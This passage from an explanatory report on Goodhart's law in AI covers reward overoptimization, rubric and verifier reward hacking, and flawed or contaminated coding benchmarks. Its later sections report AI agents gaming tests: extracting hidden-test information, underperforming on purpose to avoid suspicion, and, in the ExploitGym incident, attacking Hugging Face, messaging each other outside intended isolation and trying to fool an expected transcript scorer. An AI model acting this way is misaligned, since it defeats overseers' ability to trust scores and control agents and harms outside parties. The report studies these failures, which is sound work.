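Most of the gain comes from the first 10 answers, and it declines slowly after the peak. It would disappear at d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 and disappears at d = 7.39.

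Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near zero KL divergence, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach both the gains and the losses, so a safe amount for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

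Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, despite the difference in size, and had a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

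Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form. Independent normal noise would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it, so some other kind of error must cause the fall. Heavy-tailed noise is another possible cause. They interpret the coefficient *a* as partly a measure of the regressional form, since it reflects how much more slowly the gold score rises than the proxy score from the start.

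The experiment's main weakness is its synthetic judge, which makes mistakes of its own. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. Its top choice among 30,000 was a wrong answer about potholes, but the gold judge gave it 0.55, more than the sponge. The curves show averages of the judge's scores over many prompts, and the experiment cannot measure the gap between those scores and what people want. The proxies and the judge also came from the same family of models, so they may miss the same flaws that people would notice.

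### Larger judges and other training methods

Later work has found the same rise and fall in methods that train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to results from these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the curve, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

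Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. The gain grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This square root rises by only 40% over the whole range, so extra data keeps helping, but by less and less. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well.

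Their theory puts a ceiling on the gain. If gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then with N comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pN))),

where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is 13.3. Moving further than 13.3 nats from the original model then cannot raise the ceiling, because the comparisons do not contain enough information about which answers are better.

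A proxy's accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to how it behaves when a model is trained against it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained AI judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to pick the better of two stories, then used the judges to train story-writing models. On human-written stories, judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with a larger gold judge more often than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered at once produced the writer with the higher peak rating. One writer trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the matching writer trained with a judge that answered at once peaked at 961.

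The comparison is confounded because the researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently. The gold judge agreed with the Reddit votes it was meant to predict only 79% of the time, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) offers an explanation that fits the result. Optimisation ends up among the very best answers, so the proxy has to be accurate there, and its average accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence that it is.

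### Rewards based on rubrics

No program can check whether medical advice is good, so developers often write a list of criteria for each question, called a rubric, and have a language model mark which ones an answer meets. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in this way with a weaker judge, and had a stronger judge mark the model's answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. A judge that was always too strict or too generous by the same amount could not cause this divergence. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a similar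 divergence on medical questions, and found that the training judge gave credit even where the required information was entirely missing.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated a judge's errors from the rubric's. They measured how often a panel of three leading models unanimously disagreed when the training judge newly marked a criterion as met. With a weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions, while with a strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge's rate also rose by about 25 points when the trained model had 14 or 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

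Using a strong judge did not fix the rubric, however. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for containing something. This resembles the straight line in the length example, because the rubric keeps rewarding added material, which helps a short answer but can eventually make a long one worse.

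A rubric can also fail because of how it adds up points. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score on medical questions from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' separate criteria for an appropriate answer fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. It failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor, but easy points on the rubric made up for the missing decision. When the researchers grouped the same rubric criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, they recovered a third of the loss.

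The damage did not appear in creative writing in the same experiments, where AI judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's. AI judges also scored both of the medical measures, so these studies have the same weakness as the 2022 experiment.

### Rewards computed by programs

A task avoids that weakness if a computer can calculate the true score. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request. The policy depended on ten features of the request, such as the user's role. There were only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program could work out which features had decided each case. The true score rewarded explanations that cited those features and no others.

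One proxy checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so padding an explanation with irrelevant features didn't lower the score. Training on this proxy brought the proxy score to 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871. In one padded explanation, the model cited eight features when three would have been enough.

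Other flawed proxies behaved differently. Random marking errors slowed learning, while errors that didn't change how explanations were ranked did no harm. A proxy that checked only the words "allow" or "block" reached its maximum almost immediately, and the model then learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The padding proxy did varying amounts of damage in all 10 replication runs, and the damage was clear in seven.

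A checker's error rate therefore matters less than whether optimisation can exploit its errors. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to every problem, so its error rate was always the same. The trained model was right 97.4% of the time when the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem. When it was the same for all of them, accuracy averaged 84.0%, though results varied widely between runs. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding a wrong answer to one problem makes that answer more likely on others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. If the checker accepts the same wrong answer on every problem, no rejections offset the rewards.

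Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Some found that a checker with a random error rate of up to 20% lowered performance by less than one percentage point, while others found that systematic errors could make training collapse.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same divergence in practice, in an AI agent trained to answer questions by searching for information. Its reward combined points for correct answers, which were the hardest to earn, with points for searching, citing sources and following the required format. By step 1,000 the reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of test answers that exactly matched the correct one had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

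### The parallel with overfitting

Machine-learning researchers have long known a similar rise and fall in overfitting, where a model trained for too long on a limited set of examples may keep improving on them while getting worse on new ones. Gao and colleagues treat this as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which M is the score on the training examples and G includes performance on examples the model hasn't seen. In both settings, M and G improve together until optimisation runs out of changes that improve both. Further gains in M then come from peculiarities of the proxy and can make G worse.

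The parallel with overfitting is closest when a reward model learns from too few correct labels. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both found that more comparisons help in that case. The parallel is weaker when the labels measure the wrong thing. In ordinary overfitting, M and G are the same quantity measured on different examples, so collecting more examples closes the gap. More insurance claims would have helped the hospital software predict spending, but it would still have been predicting spending rather than illness.

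The usual test for overfitting, which checks the model on examples set aside from training, can also fail here. It works because those examples come with the right answers. If the same reward model scores the new examples, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that when a program checks answers to assign rewards, controlling the problem requires information about correctness from outside that program.

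Overfitting also differs from optimizing a faulty target in how it changes with model size. A network with just enough parameters to fit its training examples exactly often overfits badly, while a much larger one can fit them and still do well on new cases. Making a model larger does not solve the problem of a faulty target in the same way. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter model exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter model did.

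## How does acting on a measure break its link to the goal?

In the causal form of Goodhart's law, a proxy can be accurate in every case that people only observe, then become inaccurate once someone acts to change it. This can happen without luck or extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model is correct when the planner consults it, but a large group of windmills slows the surrounding wind, so the model no longer describes the site.

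### Three places to intervene

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, has separate notation for observing a measure and setting it. E[G | M = m] is the average goal value among cases that happen to score m, while E[G | do(M = m)] is the average when someone sets the score to m. These averages can differ greatly. For example, a low barometer reading predicts rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause rain.

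Manheim and Garrabrant describe three cases, distinguished by which variable the regulator changes. In the first, the regulator changes a shared cause of the measure and the goal. In their example, pupils' results on two tests correlate partly because some pupils are better at taking tests in general. If the teacher trains the whole class in that skill, scores on both tests may rise. But the pupils now differ less in the skill, so a good result on one test becomes weaker evidence of a good result on the other.

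In the second case, the regulator changes an intermediate step between the goal and the metric. An infection causes a fever, and the fever raises the reading on a thermometer. Paracetamol lowers the fever and therefore the reading, but it doesn't treat the infection. In the third case, the regulator changes the metric itself, as when a teacher alters marks in the register.

To compare the three, suppose that every variable averages zero, that each effect equals its cause plus random error, and that the regulator sets one variable to 2 for everybody.

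| Variable set to 2 | Average M afterwards | Average G afterwards | Why M no longer separates good cases from bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause of M and G | 2 | 2 | The remaining differences in M are random error |
| Intermediate step from G to M | 2 | 0 | The remaining differences in M are random error |
| M itself | 2 | 0 | Every case has the same score |

If the regulator acts on the shared cause, the goal improves as much as the metric M, but problems arise if the regulator keeps using M to rank people or decide what to do next. In the other two cases, M improves and the goal doesn't, so anyone who looks only at M will count the intervention as a success.

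### A heart-rhythm proxy and a rise in deaths

Medicine has tested this kind of proxy more rigorously than any other field, because doctors can assign treatments at random and count the deaths. People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Fleming and DeMets's 1996 review, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, put the risk of dying from heart complications at almost four times the usual level in people with such rhythm disturbances. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients whose rhythm disturbances were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took the drugs, although no trial had yet established that suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths.

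The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether reducing extra heartbeats with drugs improved survival. It recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but mild symptoms or none. According to the official summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly to see whether they reduced the extra beats. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80%, and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90%, entered the main comparison, in which they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits (75%) had reached this stage (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The drugs had therefore already improved the proxy in every patient whose survival the trial compared.

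The organisers stopped the encainide and flecainide groups early. In the final count, after an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

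The death rate was 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% without them, or about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. Most of these came from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs seemed to be controlling. Fainting, angina and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who watched heart recordings and minor complications would have had little reason for alarm. A follow-up trial of moricizine also ended early because more patients died on the drug.

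None of the three simple cases predicts this much harm. If extra beats are merely a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them changes the metric and leaves the danger where it was, so the death rate should have stayed the same. Fleming and DeMets list four ways for such a proxy to fail:

- the proxy is not on the path from the disease to the outcome;
- the disease causes harm by several paths, and the treatment blocks only the path that runs through the proxy;
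- the treatment works by a path that does not involve the proxy;
- the treatment also affects the outcome in ways that have nothing to do with the disease.

The first two can explain why a treatment that improves the proxy brings little or no benefit, and the third can explain why a proxy may fail to show a real benefit. The fourth, some harmful action of the drugs themselves, most easily explains the extra deaths. The trial's final analysis did not explain the mechanism.

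A proxy can also be reliable for one intervention and misleading for another. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets, hormones and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total mortality was 1% higher. A later Scandinavian trial of one drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. So to be valid for a particular treatment, a proxy has to capture that treatment's whole effect on the outcome. This is a much stronger requirement than correlation, and verifying it usually takes a trial.

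The same caution applies to the drug trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the trial's result to forms of heart disease it had not covered.

### How SWE-bench scores a code change

AI developers have no equivalent of the placebo group, but one widely used coding benchmark is a well-documented example of the causal form. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark works. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a real bug report or request and the project's code from before a human developer addressed it. The model writes a change to the code without seeing the tests. A program then applies the change and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these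 tests check whether the problem is fixed. The second group passed both before and after, so these check that nothing else has broken. A model solves a task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because their descriptions were too vague or their tests rejected good solutions. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

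The score is a proxy for skill at repairing software. Skill leads to a correct code change, which makes the tests pass. But the projects are open source, so the human fixes are public, and developers train their models on large amounts of public code. A model's training data may therefore contain a test's questions or answers, which is called contamination. A model that has memorised a fix can produce the correct change without working it out. In that case, the developer has intervened on the code change, the intermediate step between skill and the test results.

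If a model can solve 60% of tasks it has never seen and has memorised the fixes for one-fifth of the benchmark, it will score 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%. It will rank above a model that solves 65% of tasks by skill alone, but a company that buys the first model to work on its private code will get one that solves 60% of tasks. Training on real fixes probably also teaches a model some general programming, so it may raise skill a little, but by less than it raises the score.

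A developer who gathers public code for ordinary reasons may pick up the answers to a test by accident. Collecting them deliberately to look better would be an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that 59.4% of those tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, and that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

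In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One task asked for a Python tool to show the types of variables in its diagrams. The tests imported a function named get_annotation, a name the human developer had happened to choose, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not cover. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered all three bugs that the human developer had fixed together. Another 5.1% had other faults.

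The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 audited tasks, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI selected them because a strong model, o3, often failed them, and unfair tests are most likely to be found among such tasks. About 82 of them were flawed, which is 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. o3 regularly passed those, so their tests are less likely to reject good solutions, but they could still accept bad ones. A search among failures will hardly ever find a test that is too lenient, because lenient tests let bad solutions pass.

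The second part of the investigation concerned contamination, which OpenAI first noticed when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named edit_only, which the description did not clearly call for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and a correct guess that it dated from around version 4.1 of the software.

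To look for the same thing in other models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw them out. A separate AI judge checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the examples chosen for publication. All three models reproduced details of fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one task after seeing a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash supplied the corrected line when given only a task's ID number.

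These examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores. A model can remember a fix under persistent questioning and still not use it when solving the task. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work, but it did not publish the share of tasks affected or an estimate of each model's score without those tasks.

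Older evidence suggests that the effect can be large. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two earlier sets of programming exercises. They found that models did better on the exercises most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Part of that gap could exist because exercises that appear often in public code are easier.

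### SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, had built it with longer and more realistic tasks. The same questioning method had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

OpenAI retracted the recommendation less than five months after making it. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the announcement to 8 July 2026.

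This audit began with the whole public set, so its 30% is not comparable with the earlier 59.4%. An automated filter checked each task, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks independently. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the set. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some faults were familiar, such as overly strict tests and descriptions that left out requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. Other descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour.

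The new audit also found tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. An independent reviewer had warned about it in February, the day after the original recommendation. The reviewer used Claude to check 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, and the most common problem was that the tests barely touched the behaviour they were meant to check. Lenient tests were much easier to find in a random sample than they would have been among failed tasks.

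Models were passing broken tasks too. If 34.1% of tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 65.9%. The best score was 80.3%, so at least 14.4 points came from broken tasks. Lenient tests can account for at most 9.4 of those points. The other 5 or more must have come from tasks with a different main fault, such as a test that required an unstated detail. A model could pass these by guessing well, by following the project's conventions in nearby code, or by reproducing a memorized answer.

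The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro in mid-June because some models were copying the correct solution from the project's history, which was available during the test. The next section covers models that interfere with their scoring in this way.

Developers knew about the risk of memorisation before the July audit but still published their scores. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI added an asterisk and a note about evidence of memorisation to its Pro score when it announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and that Anthropic included a similar footnote when it released Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra also objects that OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual Pro tasks, which would have let others recalculate the scores without the broken tasks.

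### Contamination, broken tests and narrow coverage

Only contamination is a causal Goodhart effect. It appears after the benchmark is in use, when a developer's training raises the score without a matching gain in skill. A test that requires an unstated function name was unfair when it was written, just as spending was a poor proxy for illness before any hospital used the software. Narrow coverage is also present from the start. The tests check only part of what people want from a code change, so a model can pass them without cheating and still do poor work.

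Contamination and badly designed tasks also need different remedies. New tasks that no model has seen remove contamination for a while, but they will be as unfair or narrow as the old ones if the designers build them the same way. Carefully reading the task descriptions and tests finds broken tasks but cannot show what a model has memorised.

The faults interact, as in the edit_only task. An unfair test lowers the scores of all models that have to work from the description, but a model that has seen the original fix avoids this penalty. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the penalty on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of 98 larger programming tasks with 35 published runs. In 25 of the tasks, at least one test depended on a name or file location that the description neither stated nor implied. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared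 with 48.4% for comparable parts without one.

That comparison could reflect harder tasks, so Ding also ran a direct experiment. Removing one hidden name from the correct solution stopped the tests from compiling in 126 of 128 cases. The ranking of the models held up when Ding removed the affected tests, which suggests that the fault hurt most models to a similar degree, although it favoured those that reproduced the original names. Among four other benchmarks, the problem affected a third or more of the tasks where the designers had taken descriptions from release notes or AI-written summaries, but almost none where they had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

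### What maintainers would accept

Narrow coverage is harder to measure because someone has to judge whether the goal was met without relying on the tests. In March 2026, researchers compared SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgement of four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which are three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. The changes covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. For each change, the maintainers decided whether to merge it, meaning add it to the project, or ask for more work.

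Code reviewers often disagree, so the researchers also slipped in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. The researchers treated that figure as the most a model could reasonably achieve and divided each model's approval rate by it, so a model with 34% approval received an adjusted score of 50%.

After the adjustment, approval was still 24.2 percentage points below the automated score on average (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The results were similar under a gentler standard, which counted a change as a success if a maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

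The maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests for three main reasons. Some did not solve the reported problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests might have caught the first two kinds of fault, but tests rarely measure the third. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed without fixing the problem. Claude 4 Opus had fewer outright failures but drew more complaints about quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

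A Goodhart effect would require the gap to grow as developers pushed scores higher. A constant gap of 24 points would only make the benchmark an optimistic proxy. The study's evidence that the gap grew is weak. Approval rose more slowly than the automated score, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), but this difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. It fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the researchers kept only models that had been the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, the difference was in the opposite direction.

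The researchers caution that the gap does not prove the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because the models had a single attempt, while a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints. The maintainers lacked some of their usual automated checks, were judging old problems, and may have recognised a few of the human fixes. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and its successors may do better. The researchers still regard benchmarks as useful evidence for comparing models.

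The study assumed that maintainers would also reject every change that failed the automated tests. As a check, the maintainers looked at 31 failed changes from 27 tasks, and found a valid change that the tests had wrongly rejected in only one task. OpenAI's audit, however, found unfair tests in most of the difficult tasks its engineers examined. These findings can both be right, since a change that fails an unfair test may also have real faults, and a maintainer may refuse a change that technically works. But 27 tasks is a small sample, and the researchers did not choose it at random, so it can't show how often SWE-bench Verified rejects good work.

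Later benchmarks have tried to narrow this gap. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), for example, grades code by criteria from open-source maintainers.

### Weak validity beyond coding

Problems of this kind are common outside programming. *Measuring what Matters*, a systematic review published by Andrew Bean and colleagues in November 2025, covered 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Twenty-nine expert reviewers assessed what each benchmark was meant to measure, how its designers chose the tasks and how they scored the answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. One of the review's eight recommendations is to prepare for contamination. Most of the others concern construct validity more directly. They include defining the ability being tested, choosing tasks that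 represent it, and explaining why a high score is evidence of it.

Outsiders can examine published benchmarks in this way, but Ganhotra notes that companies now also advertise scores on private ones. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported 73.1% on an internal programming test, against 68.5% for the previous model, without describing the tasks or how anyone had checked them. Keeping a benchmark private makes contamination less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from finding unfair tests or narrow coverage.

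## What happens when the system being measured responds to the measurement?

In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, an agent with its own aims, such as a person, a company or an AI system, exploits the proxy or the way someone uses it. A pupil who expects a test may change what they do, and so may an AI agent, whereas a doctor's plan to take a patient's temperature does not change the fever.

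Words such as "aim" and "belief", when applied to AI systems here, are shorthand for patterns in what a system does and in the reasoning it writes down. None of the evidence below depends on whether the system has experiences.

### Where the conflicting aim comes from

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents that already had other aims from agents whose aims a regulator has changed with an incentive. A fraudster who learns the amount above which a bank's software flags payments, and keeps every theft below it, is an agent of the first type. The software affects how the fraudster steals, but the fraudster already wanted to steal. The equivalent worry about AI is scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. In controlled tests, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies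 deceptive behaviour in AI, found behaviour consistent with scheming in several leading models.

The usual example of a perverse incentive is the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial Delhi that is doubtful because no good contemporary evidence supports it. In the story, British officials worried about venomous snakes paid a bounty for every dead cobra, and residents began to breed cobras to collect it. When the officials cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their snakes, and the city had more cobras than before. Campbell's Texarkana contractors, whose pay depended on pupils' test scores, are a better-supported example.

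The remedy depends partly on whether the measurement created the motive to game it. Cancelling a bounty on snakes removes the reason to breed them, but switching off a bank's fraud-detection software would only make theft easier, because thieves would want the money anyway.

A proxy's good record offers little protection against gaming, as an invented example shows. An agent has ten hours. Each hour of real work raises both the goal G and the proxy M by 1, and each hour of gaming raises M by 3 and G by nothing. While nothing depends on M, the agent has no reason to game it, so M and G both reach 10. Once someone rewards the agent according to M, its best plan is to game for all ten hours, which gives M = 30 and G = 0. If the measurer detects and cancels a share c of the gamed points, an hour of gaming adds 3(1 − c) to M, which is more than an hour of work adds as long as c is below two-thirds.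 If real work cannot raise the score at all, any chance of undetected gaming makes gaming the better plan.

### Developers who game a test and models that do

Meta's customised Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena was the developer's choice, as is deliberately training a model on a benchmark's answers. In such cases the model itself may have no tendency to cheat. But the models that copied solutions from the project's history on SWE-Bench Pro found that shortcut themselves during the test. Their developers may not have wanted this, and the behaviour can harm the developers because customers are likely to meet it in ordinary work. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might change the program's tests instead.

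Disclosure rules like Arena's can restrain developers, but they don't stop a model from finding its own shortcut. Preventing that requires changing the model's training or fixing the flaw in the test that allows it.

Reward hacking means gaining a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several recent cases. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect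 score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model's score therefore reflected its estimate of what a checker would find plausible.

### The ExploitGym incident

The largest documented case began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI started a series of runs on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each task gives an AI agent a piece of software and one specified flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model, and some had large enough budgets to work for days. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’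 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not allow anyone to break in. Wijk and colleagues explain that the benchmark's designers included these tasks by mistake, since it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. The instructions ruled out every other route, so an agent could pass these tasks only by cheating, and one that followed the instructions could pass at most 60–70% of the benchmark. Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given an impossible task.

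OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. On 8 July one of them found it could leave messages in an internal software repository they all used, and others soon replied. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the test.

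Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into anything, but most avoided relying on them. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would read each agent's transcript, the record of its actions and reasoning, and disqualify any flag obtained by the wrong route. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to make a false solution look genuine to that scorer. OpenAI had not built the transcript check, so the flags would have passed anyway.

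The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 hoped to find a solution or records of earlier attempts. Around 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and around 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail.

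An agent can respond only to the measurement it expects, so an imaginary check affected behaviour as a real one would have. Because the task was impossible, honest work earned nothing, and expecting a check led the agents to cheat more elaborately. People usually expect the prospect of a check to discourage cheating.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One declined to join, and another blocked a proposal to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. These objections rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting people, according to a scan of the transcripts, but none did.

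Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments that might help the others. This doesn't fit the idea that each agent simply maximises its own score. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate, which might explain the behaviour, but the investigation didn't cover that question.

### False records and their intended audience

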